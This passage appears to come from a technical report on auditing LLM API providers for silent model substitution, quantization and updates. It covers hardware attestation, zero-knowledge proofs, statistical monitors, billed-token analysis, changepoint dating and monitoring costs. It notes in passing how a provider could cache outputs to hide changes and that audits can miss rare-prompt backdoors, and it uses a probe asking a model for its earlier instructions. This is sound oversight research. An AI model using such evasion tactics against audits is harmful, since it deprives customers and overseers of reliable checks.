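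The slowdown from using a TEE has become small. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip, the TEE reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 at once. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on newer B200 chips with well-configured software. Standard configurations lost 30% to 40%, mainly because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to every command sent to the chip, and a server may send hundreds of commands per token. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they note that Nvidia reports a similar result.

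Providers can already rent suitable machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for TEEs with H100 chips. The remaining obstacles are adoption and trust. Customers must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and Song notes that attestation for these chips does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that recent designs have sacrificed resistance to physical attacks for speed. This is a serious weakness here because the suspected provider may own the building that houses the machines. Asad and Grunseid did not test security.

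### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights. For a given request, it then produces a proof that those weights generated the answer, and anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights, so it suits closed models.

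Cryptographic proofs of inference used to be far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama 2 7B with zkLLM, a 2024 system. Two newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one for open-weight models and compares it with the other, FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic.

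| System | Model | Proving time on one chip | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one output token, and it does not check random sampling. Sable covers the whole answer, including the sampling. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. That is too slow and expensive for every request, but a customer could ask for proofs of a few answers chosen at random after receiving them. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 4% to 5% to the provider's computing costs. A provider that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers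 would fail about one proof in ten.

A larger obstacle is that both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, so the provider has to serve that version too. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B matches the usual 16-bit model's top token at only 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models, though, scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

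FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, tries to avoid this problem. The provider runs its normal software, records the computation and later proves randomly chosen pieces of it. With the default settings, a valid proof shows that less than half of the computation was wrong, which is enough to catch the replacement of a whole model. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's full demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The argument that the proofs reveal nothing is incomplete, and as of November 2026, FlashProve-Next is a research prototype.

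### Can tests on text alone settle the matter?

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method reliably audits a determined provider, and the evidence supports them. The rank test is the best one for open-weight models on ordinary prompts, yet it can't detect some 8-bit copies even when they answer every request. Any test with a limited budget will miss a small enough share of substituted answers, and a pass doesn't cover requests that the tester didn't send.

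A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model saves money only on the answers that model supplies. In the API-TAIL experiments, 200 ordinary requests were enough to detect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash every time it supplied 10% of the answers. To escape such an audit, a provider would have to substitute well under 10% of its answers, giving up more than nine-tenths of the savings from full substitution. This argument is weaker for close relatives of the claimed model, which are harder to detect but also tend to harm customers less.

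Many customers can also test the same provider. If each audit has only a 30% chance of detecting a substitution, ten independent audits have a 97% chance of detecting it at least once. But at a 5% false-positive rate, ten audits of an honest provider have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so customers would need to combine their results before accusing the provider.

Text-only tests can make large substitutions risky and less profitable, but they can't certify that a provider is honest. Repeated failures on fresh prompts are a good reason to ask the provider for a seed or an attestation. Either can show what the provider serves from then on, but an attestation obtained today doesn't show which model answered last month's requests.

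## Planning a monitoring budget

The yearly cost of monitoring one endpoint is

$$C = M\, r\, \big(t_{\text{in}}\, p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\, p_{\text{out}}\big) + C_{\text{ref}}$$

where $M$ is the number of tests a year, $r$ the number of requests per test, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ the input and output tokens per request, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ their prices. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the one-off cost of the reference sample.

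A border-input test on GPT-4.1 might use three one-token answers to each of five prompts, for a total of 15 requests. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. The prompts are only a token or two long, but providers also charge for the markers around them. Parikh paid for 12 input tokens when asking GPT-4o "What is today's date?", about seven more than the question contains. At eight input tokens per request, each request costs $0.000024 and the whole test costs $0.00036.

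The test costs $3.15 a year if run hourly and $0.13 if run daily. Finding the border inputs and collecting 50 reference answers to each takes perhaps 1,750 requests, or $0.04. That is negligible for the hourly monitor but about a quarter of the daily monitor's first-year bill.

### What the published figures buy

Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues give yearly costs for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices, but the figures need two adjustments before a tester can compare them.

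The first is the token price. The logprob paper uses $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which are OpenAI's rates for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. The border-input cost figure is consistent with the same rates. At the standard GPT-4.1 rates, every cost figure would be a third lower.

The second adjustment matters more. The logprob paper's token counts imply that its yearly costs cover one answer per prompt each hour, but its accuracy figures come from tests that use ten answers per prompt. The border-input cost covers a complete test every hour. The fourth column below gives the cost of a complete hourly test for every method, at standard prices.

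| Method | Published yearly cost | Requests an hour at that cost | Full test every hour, standard prices | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | $0.14 | 1 | $0.9 | 0.915 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 | 15 | $1.5 | 0.90 |
| MMD, original settings | $146 | 25 | $970 | 0.670 |
| MMD, temperature zero | $67 | Not given | $45 | 0.88 |
| Algebra questions | $332 | 100 | $2,200 | 0.878 |

The border-input and temperature-zero rows come from the later paper, which used more models and smaller changes, so their AUCs are not strictly comparable with the others. The $0.14 option is still practical, since the team's live monitor sent only one request an hour. It saves money but adds a delay, because a change shows up fully only once new responses have filled the monitor's 24-hour window.

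The two MMD figures differ because they describe different tests. The $146 version uses Gao and colleagues' original settings, with long answers at temperature 1. The $67 version came closest to an AUC of 0.9 when Chauvin and colleagues searched over settings, including a temperature of zero, for the later paper. If the $67 covers a full test, as the border-input figure does, the real gap between the two versions is about twentyfold. A tester who has only text and wants to monitor with MMD should therefore tune it first.

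Benchmarks cost more. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips that ran a version of HELM Lite, a broad benchmark, on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, or $0.25 per run, and stopped after 40 days because of the expense. At that rate, monitoring one model for a year would cost $365.

Parikh spent $7.20 on a one-off audit of 104 endpoints, which took 36,918 calls and cost about seven cents per endpoint. Repeating the audit every week on ten similar endpoints would cost about $36 a year. It would catch a replaced model but miss most small updates.

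### What raises the bill or blocks cheap probes

Reasoning is the most likely thing to make a cheap probe expensive, because providers bill it as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no way to turn reasoning off, and the model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In Parikh's study, Grok 4.7 used between 29 and 498 reasoning tokens per call on simple messages. A probe that uses 200 reasoning tokens costs about a cent on GPT-6 Astra, some 400 times as much as the GPT-4.1 probe. Some open-weight endpoints have the same problem. In the border-input survey, several Qwen3 endpoints returned visible text only with a budget of at least 256 reasoning tokens.

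If the reasoning is also hidden, border inputs are of little use. Collecting forty one-word answers a week from ten such endpoints would cost about $210 a year and would at least detect a switch to a different model.

A provider can also set a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI still accepted them through its own API. A probe that produces all 16 tokens costs six times as much as a one-token probe, but the tester can still run the same test by using only the first token.

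Hidden context increases the number of input tokens billed. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, which at GPT-4.1's input price would cost about 100 times as much as the short probe. Prompt caching lowers the cost, because providers charge less for opening text they have already processed. From the second call on, 1,152 of the 1,247 tokens came from the cache. With GPT-4.1's discount for cached input, each of those calls would cost about 30 times as much as the short probe.

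Caching whole answers is more harmful. If a gateway replays its stored answer to a repeated prompt, three answers to a border input will always agree, as they would if the tie between the model's top tokens had collapsed. Once the stored answer is in the reference sample, the test can't detect later changes. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also cache logprobs to hide changes, though doing so for every possible prompt would take too much memory. Caching only short prompts would push testers toward longer, more expensive ones.

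Rate limits rarely stop a small monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* lists limits of 500 requests and 30,000 tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier, and 10,000 requests a minute for the highest tiers. Gateway limits are less predictable because they can depend on all users' traffic. When OpenRouter refused requests in the border-input study, the team retried after random, increasing delays and paid nothing for the refused requests. A tester who doesn't retry will collect fewer answers at busy times, so the sample will underrepresent the server's behavior under load.

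After a real change, the tester needs to find new border inputs. At the rates in the monitoring study, finding five would take about 110 requests on GPT-4o, 470 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2,100 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even 2,100 requests are cheap at these prices, but the endpoint has no sensitive test until the search ends. Fixed prompts, such as those of Leshin and colleagues, avoid this period without a sensitive test. The tester also needs a new reference sample when a provider retires a model. For example, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Sol as its replacement.

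Testers who can wait for responses can pay less. OpenAI's batch service costs half the standard price for GPT-4.1. For several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. But a batch request may not run on the same servers as an ordinary one, so a tester who uses the discount should collect the reference data the same way and shouldn't assume the result applies to ordinary traffic.

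### Cadence and delay

With a fixed budget, testing more often means collecting fewer answers each time. If checks are $\Delta$ days apart and each detects the change with probability $\pi$, the average delay is

$$\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\pi} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Frequent checks shorten $\Delta$ but also lower $\pi$, and they need a stricter threshold to keep the number of false alarms the same.

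Suppose a tester can afford 24 answers a day to a prompt that has been returning a certain token half the time. The tester accepts one false alarm a year and looks only for an increase. The table gives approximate average delays:

| Schedule | Answers per check | Delay if the share rises to 60% | Delay if it rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24 | 30 days | Half a day |
| Weekly | 168 | 6 days | 3.5 days |
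| Monthly | 730 | 15 days | 15 days |
| One answer an hour, added up with CUSUM | – | 9 days | 1.5 days |

The daily check has only a 3% chance of detecting the smaller shift on any given day. The monthly check is almost certain to detect it, but by then the change will be two weeks old on average. CUSUM, tuned here to the smaller shift, is a good compromise for a tester who doesn't know how large the change will be.

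Infrequent checks can also miss a temporary change. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 was live for four days, so a weekly check through that product had a three-in-seven chance of not running in that time.

### A two-stage plan for ten endpoints

A small team can avoid much of this trade-off by running a cheap test often and paying for a larger one only when the cheap test flags a possible change. The plan below assumes ten endpoints that are priced like GPT-4.1, return only text, answer without reasoning, and have at least five border inputs each.

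In the first stage, the team sends 15 one-token probes to each endpoint every six hours, three for each of five prompts. A prompt fails if its three answers are all the same or include a token absent from the 50 reference answers. The larger test starts when at least four of the five prompts fail on two checks in a row.

If ties are evenly balanced and nothing has changed, each prompt fails a quarter of the time, and four or more fail together in one check out of 64. The probability of this happening in two checks in a row is about 1 in 4,096. Ten endpoints get 14,600 checks a year, so the team should expect three or four false triggers a year, or about eight if the ties are split 60–40. It is worth choosing the most balanced ties and watching the first week, when four or more prompts should fail together in about four checks across all ten endpoints. If this happens much more often, the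 ties are lopsided or the server is noisy, and the team should raise the threshold.

If all five ties collapse, the trigger comes nine hours after the change on average. It comes just as quickly if one survives, which is why the rule doesn't require all five to collapse. If two survive, it takes about two days.

The second stage is a Hamming MMD test with 25 prompts and 50 answers to each, or 1,250 requests at temperature 1. It uses 50 answers per prompt because a test with only 10 often fails to detect an 8-bit copy of a small model. The team spreads the requests over 24 hours so that the result doesn't depend on one busy hour, and rejects at a p-value of 1%. It must collect the reference for this test at the start, also over a full day, because after an alarm it is too late to sample the old model.

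The team also runs the second stage once a quarter, even if nothing has triggered it. Border inputs use one token at a temperature near zero, so they can miss a change in how the server samples longer answers.

The two live studies suggest between 9 and 24 real changes a year across ten endpoints. The budget uses the higher figure, adds eight false triggers, and allows 60 input and 50 output tokens for each second-stage request.

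| Item | Requests a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage checks | 219,000 | $5.30 |
| Border inputs and their references, 10 at the start and 24 after changes | 59,500 | $1.40 |
| Second-stage references, likewise | 42,500 | $22.10 |
| Second-stage tests after 32 triggers | 40,000 | $20.80 |
| Quarterly second-stage tests | 50,000 | $26.00 |
| Total | 411,000 | $75.60 |

Running the second-stage test every day instead would cost about $2,400 a year. With OpenAI's 16-token minimum, the two-stage plan would cost up to $109. At the average prices in the border-input study's live monitoring ($0.38 and $1.20 per million tokens), it would cost about $12.

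At a 1% threshold, the eight false triggers produce 0.08 false confirmations a year and the 40 scheduled tests produce 0.4, so the team should expect about one false alarm every two years. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the two stages as independent. A server that behaves differently for several days could break the ties and also shift the longer answers. At these prices, the staff time spent on each alarm will probably cost more than the queries, so a stricter threshold can be worth some lost sensitivity.

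The second test is less sensitive to small updates than the first. If it passes, any change is probably too small to detect with 1,250 answers, but the trigger may still have been correct. If the ties stay broken for several days, the team should record a small lasting change and find new border inputs.

### When to share a monitor

Users of a popular endpoint want much the same information about it, so they can share the results of one monitor. Leshin and colleagues already publish such results on Stability Arena. Each of their fingerprints takes 800 requests. If each request used 20 input and 5 output tokens, a fingerprint every four hours would cost about $140 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A hundred customers running it separately would spend $14,000 a year and have a hundred times as many false alarms to investigate.

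Sharing monitoring makes the most sense for expensive models, especially those that always reason, and for teams that need monitoring history from before they became customers. It also needs stable funding. DailyBench's cost of $5 a day was too much for one project, but 100 users splitting it would have paid about $18 a year each.

A public monitor is a poor substitute for a team's own tests when the team's requests take a different path, such as through a private deployment, another region or a reseller. The monitor's operator also chooses the thresholds, and a dishonest provider can learn to recognize public probes. A team with these concerns can leave the large tests to the public monitor and run the first stage privately, with its own prompts and account, for about $7 a year.

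## Investigating an alarm

When a test rejects, the tester should save the answers, settings, request times and billed token counts, which help to find the cause. The tester should also keep the probes running, because new answers help to date the change.

### Repeating the test

The sample that raised the alarm exaggerates the size of a small change. Suppose the share of "heads" has risen from 50% to 55% and the tester has 250 answers per side. The test rejects only if the observed gap is at least 8.8 points, so every sample that detects the 5-point rise overstates it by at least 75%. An estimate from a fresh sample doesn't have this bias.

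If the reference sample was unusual, testing fresh answers from the endpoint against it would repeat the first test's mistake. If the reference is a live endpoint, such as the developer's own, the tester should sample it again on the same day as the endpoint under test. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports four identical audits of Gemini 3 Flash, about two weeks apart, in which the model's accuracy at the low reasoning setting ranged from 71% to 87%. A reseller that passed on every request faithfully could therefore fail a comparison with last month's official answers. If the reference is the endpoint's own earlier answers, the tester can reserve part of the original sample for confirmation tests.

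If the second test passes, the first alarm may have been false. But the change may also have been temporary, or too small for the second test to detect reliably.

### Dating the change

Suppose the tester knows the distributions before and after the change, $p_0$ and $p_1$. The likelihood-based estimate of the last observation before the change is the $t$ that makes the whole record most probable:

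$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \left[\sum_{i \le t} \ln p_0(X_i) + \sum_{i > t} \ln p_1(X_i)\right]$$

A tester who runs CUSUM can get this estimate from the recorded running total, because the estimated change starts just after the total was last at zero. In the earlier example with eight observations, the total was last at zero after the second, so the best estimate is that the change began with the third. A change starting there scores 1.43, but one starting with the sixth observation scores almost as high, at 1.41. If the distributions before and after the change are unknown, the tester can estimate them for each candidate date from the answers on either side of it.

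Several dates may fit almost equally well, so the tester needs an interval. *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026) introduces CONCH, which produces one without assuming any particular distribution. If the change came after observation $t$, every ordering of the observations before the change was equally likely, and so was every ordering of those after it. CONCH repeatedly shuffles each side at random and measures how much worse $t$ fits the reordered record than the best date does. It keeps $t$ in the 95% confidence set if this gap is at least as large as in the real record for more than 5% of the reorderings.

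Suppose a daily probe returned A on four days and then B on four days. If the change came after day 2, the last six answers (A, A, B, B, B, B) all came from the same distribution. They can be ordered in 15 ways, and only the actual order is such strong evidence of a later change, so the p-value for day 2 is 1/15, or 0.067. The p-value for day 1 is 1/35, or 0.029, which excludes it at the 5% level. Day 7 is excluded by symmetry, so the 95% confidence set for the last day before the change runs from day 2 to day 6. With ten days of each answer, the set would shrink to three dates, so it is worth collecting more answers after an alarm.

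Hore and Ramdas also tried CONCH on 1,000 film reviews that switched from positive to negative after the 400th. With scores from a sentiment classifier, it narrowed the change to positions 400 and 401. When the share of positive reviews fell only from 60% to 40%, the set of possible positions ran from 326 to 463. At ten answers a day, that range would cover about two weeks.

CONCH assumes a single abrupt change and a record whose length doesn't depend on the data. A record that stops at the alarm breaks the second assumption, because it ends when the data look unusual. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) solves this problem for any monitor, provided the tester knows the distribution before the change well enough. Its method rules out a date if the observations just before it already look changed, or if those just after it still look unchanged.

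If both distributions are known, each of these checks is a bet like those used in e-value monitoring. For the true date, each bet has at most a 2.5% chance of ever multiplying the gambler's money by 40. Ruling out the dates for which a bet reaches that threshold therefore gives roughly 95% confidence when early false alarms are unlikely. For a token whose frequency rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the interval of remaining dates would extend from about 17 observations before the true date to 19 after it, or a day and a half at one answer an hour.

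The test of a date needs a stricter threshold if the monitor was likely to raise a false alarm before that date. For example, if the chance of an earlier false alarm was 40%, the test must have an error rate of 3% instead of 5%. The guarantee still applies only if the alarm was real. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can avoid this condition for a monitor that eventually raises false alarms, because after a false alarm every date in the interval is wrong.

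### Narrowing down the cause

Once the tester has a range of dates, the provider's changelog is the easiest place to look, but an empty changelog is weak evidence that nothing changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine developers that run their own APIs. Eight kept a public changelog, but no more than four recorded changes in the behavior of existing versions. Only two publicly listed the dated version that each general model name currently points to. Ten documented releases appeared under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model.

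Advance notice is also unreliable. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found promised notice periods of zero to six months. In both cases where the promise could be checked, the provider had not kept it.

Testing other providers of the same model on the same day helps locate the change. If all their answers have shifted, the cause is probably something they share, such as the tester's code, the gateway or a new release from the developer. If only one provider's answers have shifted, the gateway may have moved the tester's requests to a different provider. Leshin and colleagues found that, over two days, each provider's answers for Kimi K2 were closest to its own earlier or later answers. A tester with recent samples from each provider can therefore often tell which one is answering.

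The next step is to compare the answers with known models, for example with the one-word classifier, and to check the billed input tokens. The table shows what a tester would typically find:

| Cause | Closest known model | Billed input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | A different model | Change by amounts that vary with the text |
| Another release from the same developer | The same model or a relative | Sometimes unchanged |
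| Added system prompt | Usually the same model | Rise by a fixed amount |
| Quantization or new hardware | Usually the same model | Unchanged |

A tester often can't tell the causes in the last row apart without the provider's help. The cause of the December 2025 alarm became clear when Parasail confirmed that it had moved its Kimi K2 endpoint to new hardware. The alarm was correct, because the outputs had changed, but a customer who accused Parasail of replacing the model would have been wrong.

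### What billed tokens reveal

Providers normally bill for all the text the model processes, including template markers and hidden instructions. A fixed system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every message, while a different tokenizer changes the count by an amount that varies with the text. Sending several kinds of text and comparing the token counts with those from other providers of the same model can therefore help a tester distinguish the two.

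In Parikh's audit, three of the four endpoints that didn't match their advertised models had constant surpluses of 12, 19 and 79 tokens. The 19-token surplus, on the Kimi K2.5 endpoint, fell to one token when Parikh sent a system prompt, which suggests that the provider adds its own system prompt only when the customer doesn't send one.

A surplus of billed tokens alone is poor evidence of substitution. Of the 95 endpoints that Parikh could compare with others, 19 had a surplus, and 15 of those still matched the advertised model. Normal token counts don't rule out hidden text either. GPT-5 and four other models correctly stated the date, although the bills showed no extra tokens that could have contained it.

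### The endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick

Token counts were much more informative for the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick, whose one-word answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4 31B in the audit of October 2, 2026. Parikh repeated the questions four days later, with and without a system prompt, and in both cases got the same match and the same low rank for Maverick.

Parikh then sent three short messages to the endpoint and to other providers of both models. The table gives the billed input tokens:

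| Message | Suspect endpoint | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for today's date | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Asks for any earlier instructions | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| Asks for the model's name and maker | 24 | 24 | 21 |

The suspect endpoint's token counts equal Gemma's on every message. They exceed Maverick's by five, three and three tokens, so a fixed hidden prompt in front of Maverick can't explain them. The counts also agree with the endpoint's self-reported name, Gemma 4.

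On October 14, Parikh sent the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter. The provider's reply did not address the token counts. The next day, OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts. The provider did not admit to substituting the model, but a hidden prompt or a reasoning setting would not explain all of this evidence.

The evidence on the DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint was more mixed. Its token counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed 79 tokens. But it used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, while another provider's endpoint with the same 79-token surplus used 42 to 485. Its reasoning also included a line about being trained by Google, but models often invent such lines, so the line is weak evidence of a substitution.

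### Where token counts mislead

In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether token counts can show that two models belong to the same family. Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints in each of 24 pairs and repeated this three times. A pair's score is the share of texts for which the difference between the two endpoints' token counts equals the most common difference. If the endpoints differ only by a fixed prompt, the score is 1.

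Among the 12 pairs used to develop the method, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and no other pair scored above 0.53, so Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before testing the remaining 12 pairs.

Six of those 12 pairs had too few valid measurements because of rate limits, account restrictions or responses without token counts. Among the other six, the method recognized only two of the four same-family pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 85%. The method missed the pairing of Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B and that of two versions of DeepSeek V4. It correctly separated both pairs from different families.

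Different counts therefore don't show that two models are unrelated. This does not weaken the Maverick case much, because the question there was whether the endpoint served one particular model, and its counts exactly matched another model's. But equal counts don't show which weights an endpoint serves. Gemma 4 26B and 31B scored a perfect 1 in Chen's data, so the evidence for the 31B version comes from the one-word answers. A dishonest reseller could also alter the reported counts.

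### When a real change is harmless

A confirmed change may be too small to matter. With 39,000 answers per side, a test will usually detect a one-percentage-point shift in the share of "heads", but few users would notice it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues measured the effects of changes that should be harmless in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions, then reran the same weights in four ways: with the same command, on one chip instead of eight, on an older type of chip, and with different serving software. In each case, 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy moved by at most 0.14 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance. A hardware switch like Parasail's can therefore change many answers without reducing overall accuracy.

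Whether a change matters also depends on what the tester uses the model for. Facchini asked models to choose startup investments and found that they favored founders from elite universities. A year later, a model with the same name still favored them, but the effect was about four-fifths of its original size. A tester can still rely on the first audit to show that the bias exists, but not to report its size to a regulator.

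### Comparing accuracy on the same questions

To find out whether a change has made the answers worse, Kübler and colleagues compare accuracy on the same questions before and after. Only the questions whose result changed matter. Let $b$ be the number that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. If accuracy has not changed, each is as likely as the other, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least $b$ heads in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin:

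$$p = P\big(\text{Binomial}(b+c,\ \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge b\big)$$

This is a one-sided, exact version of McNemar's 1947 test. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly before a change and 480 after it, with 60 answers changing from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. The p-value is 0.028. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 50% with 48% gives about 0.19.

Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in an accuracy score comes from which questions are in the benchmark. Both runs use the same questions, so that variation cancels. If a share $f$ of the results on $N$ questions changed and accuracy is $\gamma$, the variance of the difference is about $f/N$ with pairing and $2\gamma(1-\gamma)/N$ without it. In the example, these are 0.1/1,000 and 0.5/1,000. Pairing therefore cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.2, as much as using five times as many questions would.

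Kübler and colleagues attribute an accuracy drop of only 0.3 percentage points to real degradation. They measured it on 20,282 questions, with Llama 3.3 70B using 8-bit precision for its cache and attention calculations. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.025, which is only moderate evidence because the team ran three versions of the test and flagged a model if any p-value fell below 0.05. A tester would need about 29,000 questions to detect a drop of this size 80% of the time, if answers changed at the same rate. The evidence was much stronger for the same change in precision on Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell by 0.8 points and the p-value was 0.00002.

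Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for this test. Two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B each changed about 9% of the results, but only one was less accurate than the original.

The tester needs every question's result from before the change, and so should save these results at the start. The tester can leave out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues ran the model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those whose result never varied. This almost halved the benchmark and kept more than 85% of the changed results.

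### Testing against a tolerance

A tester may care about behaviors other than accuracy, such as toxicity or translation quality. The behavioral shift audit by Richter and colleagues, the betting test with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, works for any behavior a program can score. It rejects only when there is enough evidence that the distribution of scores has moved by more than $\varepsilon$.

The tolerance is hard to choose directly because it is a distance between score distributions as measured by a neural network. Richter and colleagues recommend setting it by measuring a change the tester would accept. In one experiment, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0038, the distance in toxicity scores between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. The test then detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, each of which was more toxic than the original. At much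 higher tolerances, the test usually missed them.

In another experiment, the team set the tolerance to 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to a translation prompt. After about 100 samples, the test almost always detected that Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, had replaced Llama 3 8B. Aya's translations were much better, so the rejection reflected an improvement. The tester has to check the scores to see whether the behavior got better or worse.

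A tolerance also makes the test slower. At $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, it reduces the gambler's money by a factor of about 2,000 over 2,000 prompts, and the evidence of a change must offset that loss.

The audit needs a reliable way to score the behavior and fresh answers from both models. It can miss a backdoor that responds only to rare prompts. An outsider can use it to compare a reseller's model with the developer's, or a new version with an old one that is still available. If the old version is gone, the paired accuracy test is more practical because it needs only the saved results.
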